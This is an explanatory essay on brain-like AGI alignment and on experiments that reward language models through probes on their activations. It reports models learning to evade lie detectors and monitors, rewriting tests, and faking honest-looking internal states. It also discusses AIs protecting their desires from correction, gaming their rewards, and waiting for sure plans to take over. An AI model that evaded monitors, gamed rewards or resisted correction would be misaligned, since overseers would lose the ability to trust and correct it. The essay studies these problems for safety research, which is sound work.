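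The evidence on flooding is harder to reconcile with the idea of a trapped prior. In flooding, the patient faces the feared thing at full strength from the start, rather than working up to it from pictures. If the patient's own terror were the label, an hour with a large spider should confirm the fear, and a gradual approach should work much better. The Canadian guidelines found no evidence that either method is more effective, though patients tolerate the gradual one better.

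However, fear can return after exposure. *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* cites studies in which it did so to some degree in 19–62% of successfully treated patients. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* describes the usual explanation, which is that the old link between the cue and the danger survives and competes with a new link that the patient learns between the cue and safety. According to *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*, this explains why fear can return over time or when patients leave the place where they were treated.

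The simple predictor reproduces part of this pattern. Suppose "spider" has a weight of 1 and "therapist's office" a weight of 0, and both concepts are active during treatment, when the label is 0. They share each correction equally, so "spider" ends at 0.5 and "therapist's office" at −0.5. The patient is then calm in the office but half as frightened as before at home. If the therapist repeats the treatment in a second place, "spider" falls to 0.25, and repeating it in a third lowers the weight to 0.125. This may be one reason why, as the guidelines report, exposure works better in several settings. The predictor doesn't explain why fear returns with time alone.

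Some fears are also harder to treat than others. About 30% of people with post-traumatic stress disorder still have clinical-level symptoms after exposure therapy.

The most relevant evidence for the aliens example comes from imagined exposure, in which the patient pictures the feared thing while it is absent. The guidelines report that real exposure works better than imagined or virtual exposure immediately after treatment, but not at follow-up. If picturing a spider can weaken the fear of spiders, the brain sometimes learns from thoughts about things that aren't there, though compassion may follow a different rule.

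### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes is interested in selective updating mainly because it might protect an AI from learning its reward function too well. He describes brain-like AGI as having separate learning algorithms for beliefs and desires. The first updates when you learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the second when you try a new hobby and enjoy it. As the agent gains experience, the second algorithm makes its desires match the reward function more and more closely.

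In over-sculpting, the AI's desires fit the reward function so closely that the AI exploits the function's errors, which is specification gaming. For example, if the reward includes human feedback, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. In under-sculpting, learning stops while the AI still has desires that further rewards would have corrected. Byrnes now describes goal misgeneralization as this failure, in which motives go wrong because nothing updated them.

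An AGI would have to keep learning facts to be useful, but its designers could limit changes to its desires. Byrnes thinks this would reduce the AGI's abilities only slightly. It might acquire fewer useful habits, but it could still work out good plans by foresight. The designers would then have to decide which changes to prevent.

#### Stopping all updates early

The crudest method is to stop all updates to desires after a set time. Engineers use this method, called early stopping, to limit overfitting, in which a model learns the general pattern in its data and then starts to memorise the noise. Early stopping would help against specification gaming only if the AI learned what its designers intended before it learned the loopholes. In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described a hopeful scenario of this kind, in which human values are simpler to learn than the details of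 how people collect the training data.

Byrnes is sceptical because he expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people get annoyed as soon as they catch a lie. The AI would then have the wrong desire from the first update, so there would be no good moment to stop updating it.

Stopping the updates early works somewhat better with the simple predictor. Suppose a detected lie has a reward of −1 and activates the concepts "I misled him" and "he's annoyed". With a learning rate of 0.1, each concept has a weight of about −0.45 after ten detected lies, so the AI dislikes misleading people as well as annoying them. Undetected lies activate only "I misled him" and bring no penalty, so 20 of them would then shrink that weight to about −0.05. If the designers stopped the updates after the ten detected lies, they would preserve some real dislike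 of misleading people. But this works only if the AI already has a concept of misleading someone, and if its early lies are clumsy enough for people to catch.

Byrnes considers the penalty for drift in chatbot training a different matter, because it limits changes in behaviour, and a desire can exist without affecting behaviour. He wants to visit Paris, for example, but has never been there. An AI's desires could likewise change without affecting its behaviour until it had an opportunity to act on them.

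#### Inserting a desire and protecting it

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) proposes that developers set an AI's main desire by hand. He introduces the idea with the example of a person who becomes passionate about the moon after hearing somebody they idolise call it the best thing there is. The person then likes thoughts that involve the moon, from collecting moon-themed cards to training as an astronaut, but hates the thought of a villain blowing it up.

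The plan relies on a simple model in which the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. After an AGI had learned about the world, developers would find the concept "human flourishing" in its network and give it a very high value. They could set the values of all other concepts to 0. Recharging its batteries would then appeal to the AGI only when it thought of recharging as a way to help people flourish.

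In practice, the AGI would probably need to like useful steps, such as recharging, to some extent. The developers would therefore let it keep acquiring desires, but prevent any new desire from becoming as strong as the one they had inserted.

They could easily pick the wrong concept. If they looked for the neurons that are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they might find the concept of a person saying those words. They would also have to act after the AGI had understood flourishing but before it was able and willing to resist them. Byrnes still counts inserting desires as one of his two general approaches in *My AGI safety research* (2025), but he has become more pessimistic about it since 2023.

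#### An agent that protects its own desires

An AI might also choose to limit its own updates. It could avoid experiences that would change its desires, as a person might refuse an addictive drug. It would also have methods that people lack, such as changing its own learning rate or adding a button that lets it inspect and undo updates.

Byrnes expects capable AIs to want this by default. A man halfway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would then abandon the campaign. But people also welcome some changes in their desires, and many feel they have become wiser with age, so Byrnes doesn't consider the tendency inevitable. A commenter suggested that people accept such changes only because they don't pursue their goals very hard, and that a much more intelligent AI would be less willing to accept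 them.

Whether self-protection is good depends on what the AI wants when it starts. It would protect good desires from a faulty reward function, but also bad desires from correction. The outcome could depend on which desires the AI acquired first, and perhaps on random details of its training. This makes such an AI harder to predict than one that maximises its reward, where people can at least read the reward function and look for loopholes.

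An AI would also have little reason to protect some of its desires. A commenter imagined walking to work through a passage that smells awful. Someone who dislikes the smell wouldn't mind wearing a mask, because the mask removes the unpleasantness. If an AI's dislike of misleading people works like this, the AI may be happy to get rid of that dislike.

### When concepts change

The meaning of a desire may change even if the desire itself stays fixed, because a concept is a loose bundle of associations that change as an AGI learns more. Suppose an AGI's designers have given "helpfulness" a high value, and the AGI then considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith. This fits some associations of "helpfulness" and conflicts with others. New technology would produce much stranger cases. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the problem of extending a concept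 to such cases "concept extrapolation".

A person in this position would think about the case from several angles and notice how each felt, with their innate social drives producing a new reaction each time. An AGI without such drives would have no comparable source of reactions. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that start with no value, and so become indifferent to the people it was supposed to help.

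He thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" partly just mean "good". When you ask yourself whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, you are largely asking whether you like it. Your own innate drives produce that judgment, so the concept seems to extend easily to any case you can imagine.

Several commenters found this too pessimistic, because language models already give sensible answers to unusual moral questions. One guessed that Byrnes's moral judgments after a day's reflection would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, than to those of most people. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that science-fiction scenarios aren't really new to a model that has read many such stories and people's reactions to them. But he told another commenter that he might have been thinking about the problem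 in the wrong way. The commenters' evidence is reasonable for AIs that learn from human text, but it is much weaker for the brain-like AGI that Byrnes mainly has in mind.

Designers could avoid the problem by giving an AI a goal so precise that no discovery would make it ambiguous. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously hopeless, but he knows of no such goal that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting the world from other AIs.

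Researchers disagree about how bad under-sculpting would be. Some expect it to cause human extinction, which many researchers also expect from over-sculpting. Others expect an AI that gradually goes wrong, makes philosophical mistakes, or produces a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards the drastic outcomes but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

### The updating dilemma

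In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reduces these difficulties to the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels an AGI's conduct as honest or dishonest, and these labels train the AGI's gut reactions. If the training continues, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and the AGI might come to like a deception that the system labels as honest. If the training stops, the reactions stay the same while the concepts behind them change, so the reactions the AGI learned for honesty may no longer apply to honesty.

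He sees a similar dilemma about values. If an AI hasn't locked in the view that torture is bad, nobody can be sure it won't change its mind. But an AI that has locked in all its present values can't improve on them, and they may fit badly in a very different world.

As one commenter pointed out, an AI can exploit errors in the rewards it still learns from while some of its older desires have lost their original meaning. An intermediate amount of updating may therefore leave it with both problems.

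Byrnes says he used to go in circles, rejecting one plan because it involved continued updating and the next because it didn't. He now accepts that humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers continued updating, since that is how people already live. He hopes an AI with decent values would have the foresight to preserve the important ones. This offers only limited reassurance, because the AI must have decent values before its foresight can help.

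### The 2026 correction

Byrnes also writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that his account of the Omega case "isn't wrong", but that he had mistakenly come to associate selective updating in general with kindness. He now thinks that selective updating alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. In the Omega case, the person refuses because the reward depends on whether they believe the aliens are happy.

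The bubble tea can be used to separate these two factors. Suppose again that the tea is worth 0.3, and that an unpleasant thought costs an agent w if the agent believes it and nothing if it doesn't. Every agent in this table knows that the aliens will suffer and that nobody will ever find out:

| The unpleasant thought | Weight falls to 0.12 after 20 labels of 0 | Weight stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
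| "Somebody will find out" | +0.3, so it presses | +0.3, so it presses |
| "The aliens are suffering" | +0.18, so it presses | −0.7, so it refuses |

Protecting the fear of discovery changes nothing, because the agent is certain that nobody will discover anything. When it was less certain, this agent would be very cautious, and its overseers might mistake its caution for good character. Byrnes considers such an AI dangerous because it would wait for a plan that was almost sure to succeed.

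One commenter thought that risk aversion might still be enough, citing a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for AIs that prefer a small, safe gain to a gamble on taking over the world. People could pay such an AI to cooperate. Byrnes replied that if people asked it how to protect the world from other AIs, the same preference could lead it to give advice that merely sounded good and take the payment.

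Only one agent in the table refuses, and it needs both a reward that depends on the aliens' suffering and a weight that doesn't fade. The 2025 claim still explains how the weight could last, which the correction does not. If labels come only from people who are present, something has to stop thoughts of absent people from gradually reducing the weight. Either a pause in learning or defer-to-predictor mode would do this.

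Neither would be necessary if the predictor could also get correct labels for absent people. If every thought of suffering aliens came with a label of 1, the weight would stay at 1 while learning continued. A brain has no obvious source of such labels. An AI's designers might be able to supply them, but the AI would then also keep learning from the labels they got wrong.

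## Rewarding the internal states of artificial networks

Rewards that depend on thought are easiest to try in language models, because a researcher can record every number that a language model computes. Several teams have tried something like this since 2025. Their models learned most of what they know from human text, unlike the brain-like agents that Steven Byrnes has in mind. Both kinds of agent present the same basic difficulty, because an agent also learns from the mistakes of whatever detects its thoughts.

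### From a probe to a reward

A probe estimates from a network's activations whether something is true of the network, such as whether it is telling a lie. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation a by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Suppose a network has only two activations, and the probe multiplies them by 2 and −1 and then adds a constant of −0.5. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 2 and the probability of a lie is 0.88. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations.

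To train a probe, researchers need examples they already know to be lies or truths, labeled 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. One standard method goes through the examples and corrects each of the probe's weights a little at a time, using the same learning rule as the simple short-term predictor. The network doesn't change while the probe learns.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote about 65,000 examples with the help of other language models. Each example contains background information, a question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer. In one, an app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. They trained the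 probe on 5% of the examples, using the activations in the model's middle layer at the end of each answer.

The researchers then had to choose how high the probability must be before the probe flags an answer. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, the probe caught about 68% of the lies. With one that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught about 91%.

Their reward scheme imitates raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless the probe warns them. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1. If the probe catches a fraction t of lies, the average lie is worth

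2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above a third. So a model that couldn't tell which of its lies the probe would catch should become honest even with a rather poor probe.

### Learning to look honest

The main objection to such rewards is that an agent rewarded for thoughts that look honest may learn only to make its thoughts look honest. The reader who asked Byrnes whether his argument covers any imperfect reward had this objection in mind, since faking the internal signs of sincerity is another way to break a rule and get away with it. The reader still thought that rewarding thoughts would improve on rewarding behaviour alone. Byrnes partly agreed and said he hoped to work out whether his argument fails for certain rewards of this kind.

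*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) similarly argues that if a monitor reads a language model's reasoning and its verdict counts towards the reward, that verdict becomes part of what training maximises. The developer then has a better reward function than before, but still an imperfect one.

The earlier model of rule-breaking can include this objection. There, a violation earned 1 if nobody noticed and cost L if an overseer caught it, and the agent also lost h whenever it thought of the harm. If a probe detects that thought only with probability q, the average reward for a violation is

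1 − p(1 + L) − qh

where p is now the overseer's chance of catching the act. Let p = 1%, L = 10 and h = 1. If the probe detects 95% of such thoughts, a violation is worth −0.06, so the agent does better to obey. If it detects only half of them, a violation is worth 0.39. The probe helps, because without it a violation would be worth 0.89, but it deters the agent only if it stays accurate on the thoughts that the agent has after training. Whether probes do stay accurate is a question for experiments.

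### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave trained models with two methods that differ in how much a model can explore. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns from pairs of answers that somebody has already written and ranked, so it doesn't find out how its own answers would score. These are three of the trained models:

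| Training method | Lies caught by the probe used in training | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The second model is the most informative. Its probe catches 57% of lies, so the average lie is worth only 0.29, yet the model lied almost all the time. It must have learned to favour lies that the probe was likely to miss. This is the same problem as with the overseer who guards some files better than others, and it supports the objection.

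The other two models show that the outcome isn't inevitable. With GRPO, lying rose sharply once the probe caught fewer than about 75% of lies, but with DPO it rose slowly and stayed below 25% for realistic probes. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model can hardly adapt to a probe without feedback on which of its own answers succeed.

The amount of lying also depended on the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while with a weak one the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time. The original model had already learned to be honest, so the penalty partly rewarded staying honest. It would be less useful if the starting model were dishonest, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would use a strong penalty.

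The experiment used one dataset and a narrow definition of deception, which counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the information given to the model. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, so results for much larger models are hard to predict.

### A reader that learning cannot alter

An obvious way to protect a probe is to apply it to a network that the agent's learning doesn't change. The researcher keeps a frozen copy of the original model, gives it the text that the trained model has written, and applies the probe to the copy's activations.

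Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. They wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, checks claims in Gemma's answers and labels them as supported or false.
2. One probe learns to find the claims in an answer, and another learns to estimate whether each is false.
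3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma can maintain it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

After 360 training steps, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from placing corrections in the answer, which made Gemma more careful in the rest of it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. The original model, with the same probes and corrections but no training, achieved roughly half of the full system's reduction. The 58% reduction therefore reflects the whole system more than the effect of rewarding internal states.

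The 10-point improvement still seems real. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't just learned to say less, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. But the researchers used Gemini both to supply the labels and to judge the results, so any consistent error by Gemini would affect both, although they also checked samples by hand.

The probes were useful partly because Gemma's activations contain information that its output doesn't convey well. When Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own ratings of its corrections, from 1 to 10, to choose among 256 attempts, the chosen corrections were right nearly 15 percentage points less often than those chosen using the probes. Running the probes over the first 300 steps also cost only about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

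Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the trained model had learned to fool the reward probes, and concluded that it found correcting false claims easier than evading the probes. They accept that longer training might change this. Cundy and Gleave's results are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Their probe also read the original model's activations, yet a model still learned to lie 93% of the time. Freezing the model that the probe reads prevents the agent from altering it, but doesn't correct the probe's existing mistakes.

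Freezing the reader also makes the reward behaviorist by the two-agents test, because the frozen copy computes the same activations for the same text, whoever wrote it. The reward uses one network's internal states to judge another's behaviour. Such a reward may be very useful, but it can't reward a model for thinking honestly, only for writing text that produces honest-looking activations in the copy.

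### Reading the model as it learns

For a reward to really depend on an agent's thoughts, researchers have to read the internal states of the network they are training. Wong, Engels and Nanda did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained it on three tasks with loopholes and repeated each experiment ten times. In a programming task, the model could replace the tests that checked its work. In a medical task, it got half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third task, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by adding invented facts.

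Penalising the model whenever a probe flagged an answer did not stop it from learning to cheat in most runs on the programming task. Replacing the probe with a second language model that judged only the text worked little better. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect.

Wong and colleagues then compared these detectors with artificial ones that were given the correct answers but made errors at random. An artificial detector with 90% accuracy protected the training better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate beforehand, because its errors had no pattern for the model to learn.

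The rewards make it fairly clear why this worked. Code that runs earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. With a penalty of 3 for each accusation and a detector that is 90% accurate, the average falls to 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, which is less than honesty earns. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and honesty earns 0.65, although even this detector did no worse than the real ones.

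A developer can't make a real probe's mistakes random, but the study found other things that helped:

- **Labels from the same task.** The first probe had learned from other kinds of data. Wong and colleagues trained a new one on answers from three earlier runs, and it prevented cheating completely when they repeated those runs. On new runs it still suppressed cheating, but its readings became less reliable.
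- **Dropping answers instead of penalising them.** When the researchers simply left flagged answers out of the training, the probe's readings stayed stable, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start.
- **Easier problems.** Without any detector, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hard problems and in six of ten on an easier set, where honest attempts succeeded more often.

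Heavier penalties reduced cheating, but at the heaviest setting, with penalties proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. With a lighter penalty, cheating still increased the model's reward.

The researchers applied these lessons to the medical task, where a probe cut the rate of false agreement by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the probe cut invention by only 9 points. It detected 68% of the examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those the model produced once cheating became established, so q roughly halved. A stronger language model that read only the biographies cut invention by 86.2 points. Reading the text was much more effective than reading the activations for this task, which counts against any general claim that a thought-dependent reward is safer, though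 a better probe might have cut invention further.

The design of a probe may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that Gupta and Jenner found models could evade ordinary linear probes, while probes that pick out the most telling parts of a text were harder to evade. But Wong and colleagues used this more robust kind of probe, so good design isn't enough.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Training with a probe as a filter reduced "theatrical" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Afterwards, the probe still scored every theatrical response higher than every faithful one, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model had really changed and had not just learned to evade the probe. The ranking is good evidence that the probe could still tell the two apart. However, it doesn't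 show that a fixed threshold would still have caught the theatrical responses, because all the scores could have fallen without changing the ranking.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector out of the training to serve as a check. It should be as different as possible from the detector that affects the reward. In the programming task, a language model acting as judge lost 43 points of accuracy while Qwen trained against it. Three other judges not used in the training lost 30 to 34 points on the same answers.

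### Right answers for the wrong reasons

All these methods add a detector because rewarding answers alone misses something. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested how much it misses when the answers are graded without error.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with one test that expected a wrong result. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the faulty one. An added instruction told it to pass the tests even if that required such an exception, and it wrote one 28% of the time. The researchers then discarded every solution with an exception, checked many of the rest by hand, and kept 146. They trained the model on these solutions and the reasoning that had led to them, but without the added instruction.

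The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Every answer in its training data was honest, but half of the reasoning mentioned the tests and 32% stated an intention to pass them. A model trained on the same honest solutions, but with the instruction left in, cheated less than before.

The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. All three models cheated more than they did after training with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

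The experiment only partly supports Byrnes's view that a reward for good behaviour can leave bad motives in place. The model learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward, and those examples included the suspicious reasoning. One commenter expected the effect to mostly vanish if the model were trained on the answers alone, which the researchers hadn't tried. The experiment shows that training strengthened a written line of reasoning, which, as another commenter pointed out, isn't the same as strengthening the hidden computation behind an answer.

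### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

Some developers deliberately avoid penalising bad reasoning, even though a penalty seems natural if such reasoning can spread from honest answers. Under the policy OpenAI set out in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the automated graders that score a model during reinforcement learning do not see its written reasoning.

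The company wants to use the reasoning as evidence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If the reward depended on the reasoning, a model would have a reason to write whatever scored well, as Baker and colleagues found with their reasoning monitor. The developer would then lose a warning sign that the model is not penalized for giving. The company therefore accepts less influence over the model's reasons so that it can see them more clearly.

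Developers have found it hard to keep to the policy. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and added that Anthropic has made the same mistake with several models.

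The policy may also not be enough to keep reasoning informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) describe work at OpenAI on two rough indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, and reinforcement learning can improve the second. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

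Activations are a possible substitute, and developers face the same choice about them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, and a serious alert can lead staff to pause the work. The monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. The classifiers' output goes to a person or another program and isn't used in the reward, so training gives the model no direct incentive to change the activations they inspect.

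Prasad and colleagues combined the two uses by assigning them to different probes. The probes that detected false claims never directly affected the reward, and they still worked on the trained model's activations.

### How close this comes to the brain circuit

A probe whose score is part of the reward works in much the same way as Byrnes's short-term predictor. The experiments show that this part of his theory is workable, since a simple classifier can detect something as abstract as deception in a network's learned activity.

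The labels differ, however, because innate detectors are supposed to correct a predictor throughout life, whereas the probes in these experiments stopped learning before the model's training began. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a probe works best when its labels come from the situation where it will be used. To imitate the brain more closely, researchers would have to keep giving the probe new labels from a source the model couldn't fool.

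The timing of the reward also differs. Byrnes thinks a person feels bad while still considering a harmful plan, which can stop them from acting on it. A language model in these experiments gets its reward only after finishing an answer. GRPO also has no value function, so the model has no learned estimate of reward for evaluating a plan.

Perhaps the most important difference is that in a language model, the reward adjusts the same network that holds the concepts, including the activations that the probe reads. If beliefs and desires have separate learning algorithms, as in Byrnes's brain-like AGI, a reward changes how much the agent likes a thought, while the agent learns the concepts in that thought by predicting the world. An agent that distorted its concept of harm to avoid an unpleasant feeling would also predict harm less well.

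This could make a probe easier to defeat in a language model than a predictor would be in a brain. But separate learning would protect only the concepts, so an agent could still learn to turn its attention elsewhere, as people do when a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about.

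## Building human-like social rewards into an AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes imagines that someone has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a brain-like AGI. The AGI is already powerful and lies whenever lying benefits it, and other groups will probably build their own within a year or two. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function they should give it instead. He tries to answer them, starting from the rewards behind human compassion and pride.

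He starts with people because some of them seem to be improving the world's prospects. If people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI presumably can too, and if they can't, humanity is in trouble whatever the programmers do. He accepts that this argument needs caveats, since people are also building dangerous AI, but an AGI doesn't have to resemble the average person. Asterisk's essay on the brain's two subsystems expresses the same hope that AI safety can learn from how the innate part of the brain trains the rest.

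Byrnes has only sketched a plan. He says he hates his favourite version and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

### Which drives to copy

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He would leave out both kinds of spite, as well as loneliness, play, lust, love and the wish to be feared. He doubts that engineers would learn anything from the circuits for love that they wouldn't learn from those for sympathy and approval, although people sometimes say that an AGI must love humanity. His one reservation is that if an AGI ended up running the world, anything its designers had left out of its values, such as laughter, might disappear from the future.

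Spite looks easy to remove. In the formula for compassion, the friend-or-enemy setting f is negative for enemies, so an enemy's stubbed toe gave a reward of +0.20. If designers kept f at 0.1 or above, the same accident would give −0.04, and the AI would mildly regret it. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would still give such an AI enough reason to stop bullies.

But removing spite might make the AI less able to register what other people feel. In Byrnes's theory, a predictor learns which concept represents a feeling when the person has that feeling. If an AGI never felt spite, its predictor would never get a label for it. The AGI might know from its reading that a man wants to get even with his brother, but its reward circuit would get no signal of that desire. Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or labelling the concepts some other way.

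A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* doubted that anyone could separate friendship from enmity, because the same processes tend to produce both. The commenter expected more capable systems to resist the separation more. Byrnes's formula gives no reason to expect this, since f is a number that designers could restrict. However, two agents can fight without spite over something they both want, so restricting f wouldn't prevent conflict.

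A positive f doesn't guarantee much kindness either. In a 2026 comment, Byrnes describes caring about someone as a spectrum from compassion through indifference to schadenfreude. An AI with f = 0.01 would be close to indifferent.

### The three ingredients

The AI first needs concepts of human feelings, labelled so that the reward function can detect them. It then has to use those concepts when it thinks about people. Finally, those thoughts have to produce rewards.

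Byrnes considers three ways to get the labelled concepts:

| Method | What the designers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the brain | Give the AI feelings of its own and let a predictor learn to recognise them | They have to build human-like emotions |
| Interpretability | Let the AI watch people until it has concepts of their feelings, then find and label those concepts | The concepts change as the AI learns |
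| Write them by hand | Specify the concepts in advance | The AI still has to learn how they relate to everything else |

He thinks the third method may not even make sense. A programmer can add "grief" to a list in seconds, but the hard part is connecting it to an unopened letter or an empty place at dinner, which the AI has to learn to do from experience.

Copying the brain would give the predictor a steady supply of labels, because the AI's own feelings would keep correcting it. But nobody has a full account of human emotions and moods. Byrnes thinks a complete map of the connections in a human brain, plus a huge amount of work interpreting it, might provide one. The method also raises the question of whether the AI would suffer. Byrnes says he is less concerned about the experience of a single short-lived AGI than about the effects of its decisions.

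He currently leans towards interpretability. The AI would watch many YouTube videos and form concepts like "embarrassed" because they help it predict what people do next. The programmers would then look for those concepts in its network, much as researchers train probes on language models. This runs into the updating dilemma, because the labels can go wrong whether or not the AI keeps learning from them.

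Byrnes knows of no plausible method for the second ingredient except the brain's. An AGI could understand grief perfectly and still plan a motorway through a cemetery without thinking of the mourners. Its designers would therefore use ordinary machine learning to train face and voice detectors, which would direct the AI's attention to the person and what that person feels. They would probably also give it a small reward for paying attention to people at all.

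The third ingredient requires two kinds of experience. Videos could teach the AI sympathy, but they couldn't teach it to want approval, because nobody in them is thinking about the AI. To learn that, it would have to talk to people who can judge it. A person might give it a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer. Unlike the parents of a teenager, the designers could also choose whom the AI admires, by training a video classifier to recognise those people.

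### Happiness against people's wishes

A powerful AI whose only social reward was sympathy would want people to feel good and wouldn't care how. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. He admits there are worse futures, but thinks the vast majority of people would want something better. He would like people to be able to go on living normal lives or become something radically new, whichever they want.

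Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, because the people the AI admires would be appalled by the plan. Whether it succeeds depends on the balance between the two rewards. In the post, Byrnes argues both sides, as an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so at some strength in between, it should matter without taking over. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but replies that it's little help if nobody knows how strong that is.

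Invented numbers suggest that the right setting may not stay right. Let s be the strength of sympathy. Suppose that drugging everyone would add 10 units of pleasure but bring −5 in imagined disapproval, while helping people with what they ask for would add 3 units of pleasure and +1 in imagined approval:

Drugging: 10s − 5

Helping: 3s + 1

The AI prefers to help as long as s is below about 0.86. If it invents a drug that adds 1,000 units of pleasure and the disapproval stays at −5, it prefers to help only if s is below 0.006. A value of s that works for an AI with ordinary options could therefore fail for one that can do far more. The designers would need disapproval that grows with the size of the intrusion or rules out the plan altogether.

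The optimist also argues that normal people wouldn't force others into a machine that gave them blissful illusions. The pessimist answers that humanity may be heading that way in the long run. The dispute is hard to settle because people have never had the power to do this.

### Caring about too few beings or too many

An AI that didn't recognise people as people might be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. But an AI that recognised too many things as people might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears that it could have spent on humans.

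Human detectors are crude, yet they reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria. Engineers could build more accurate ones, which gives some reason for optimism. Byrnes tentatively prefers to tune them to people and not to animals. The AI would then treat animals well because people want it to, at least when that requires no sacrifice. This would leave animals with little protection if people stopped caring about them, or were unwilling to give up much for them.

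However, a good detector doesn't by itself determine whom the AI will care about. Someone may regard bees as little machines until a blog post changes their mind or their friends start to care about bees. People also avoid empathizing with others when it would be unpleasant, and an AI with the same rewards would have the same incentive. A commenter added that an AI might care about everyone, but much less about people who are distant or hold different views. It could then favour one country's security over everybody else's lives, even if it didn't regard foreigners as objects.

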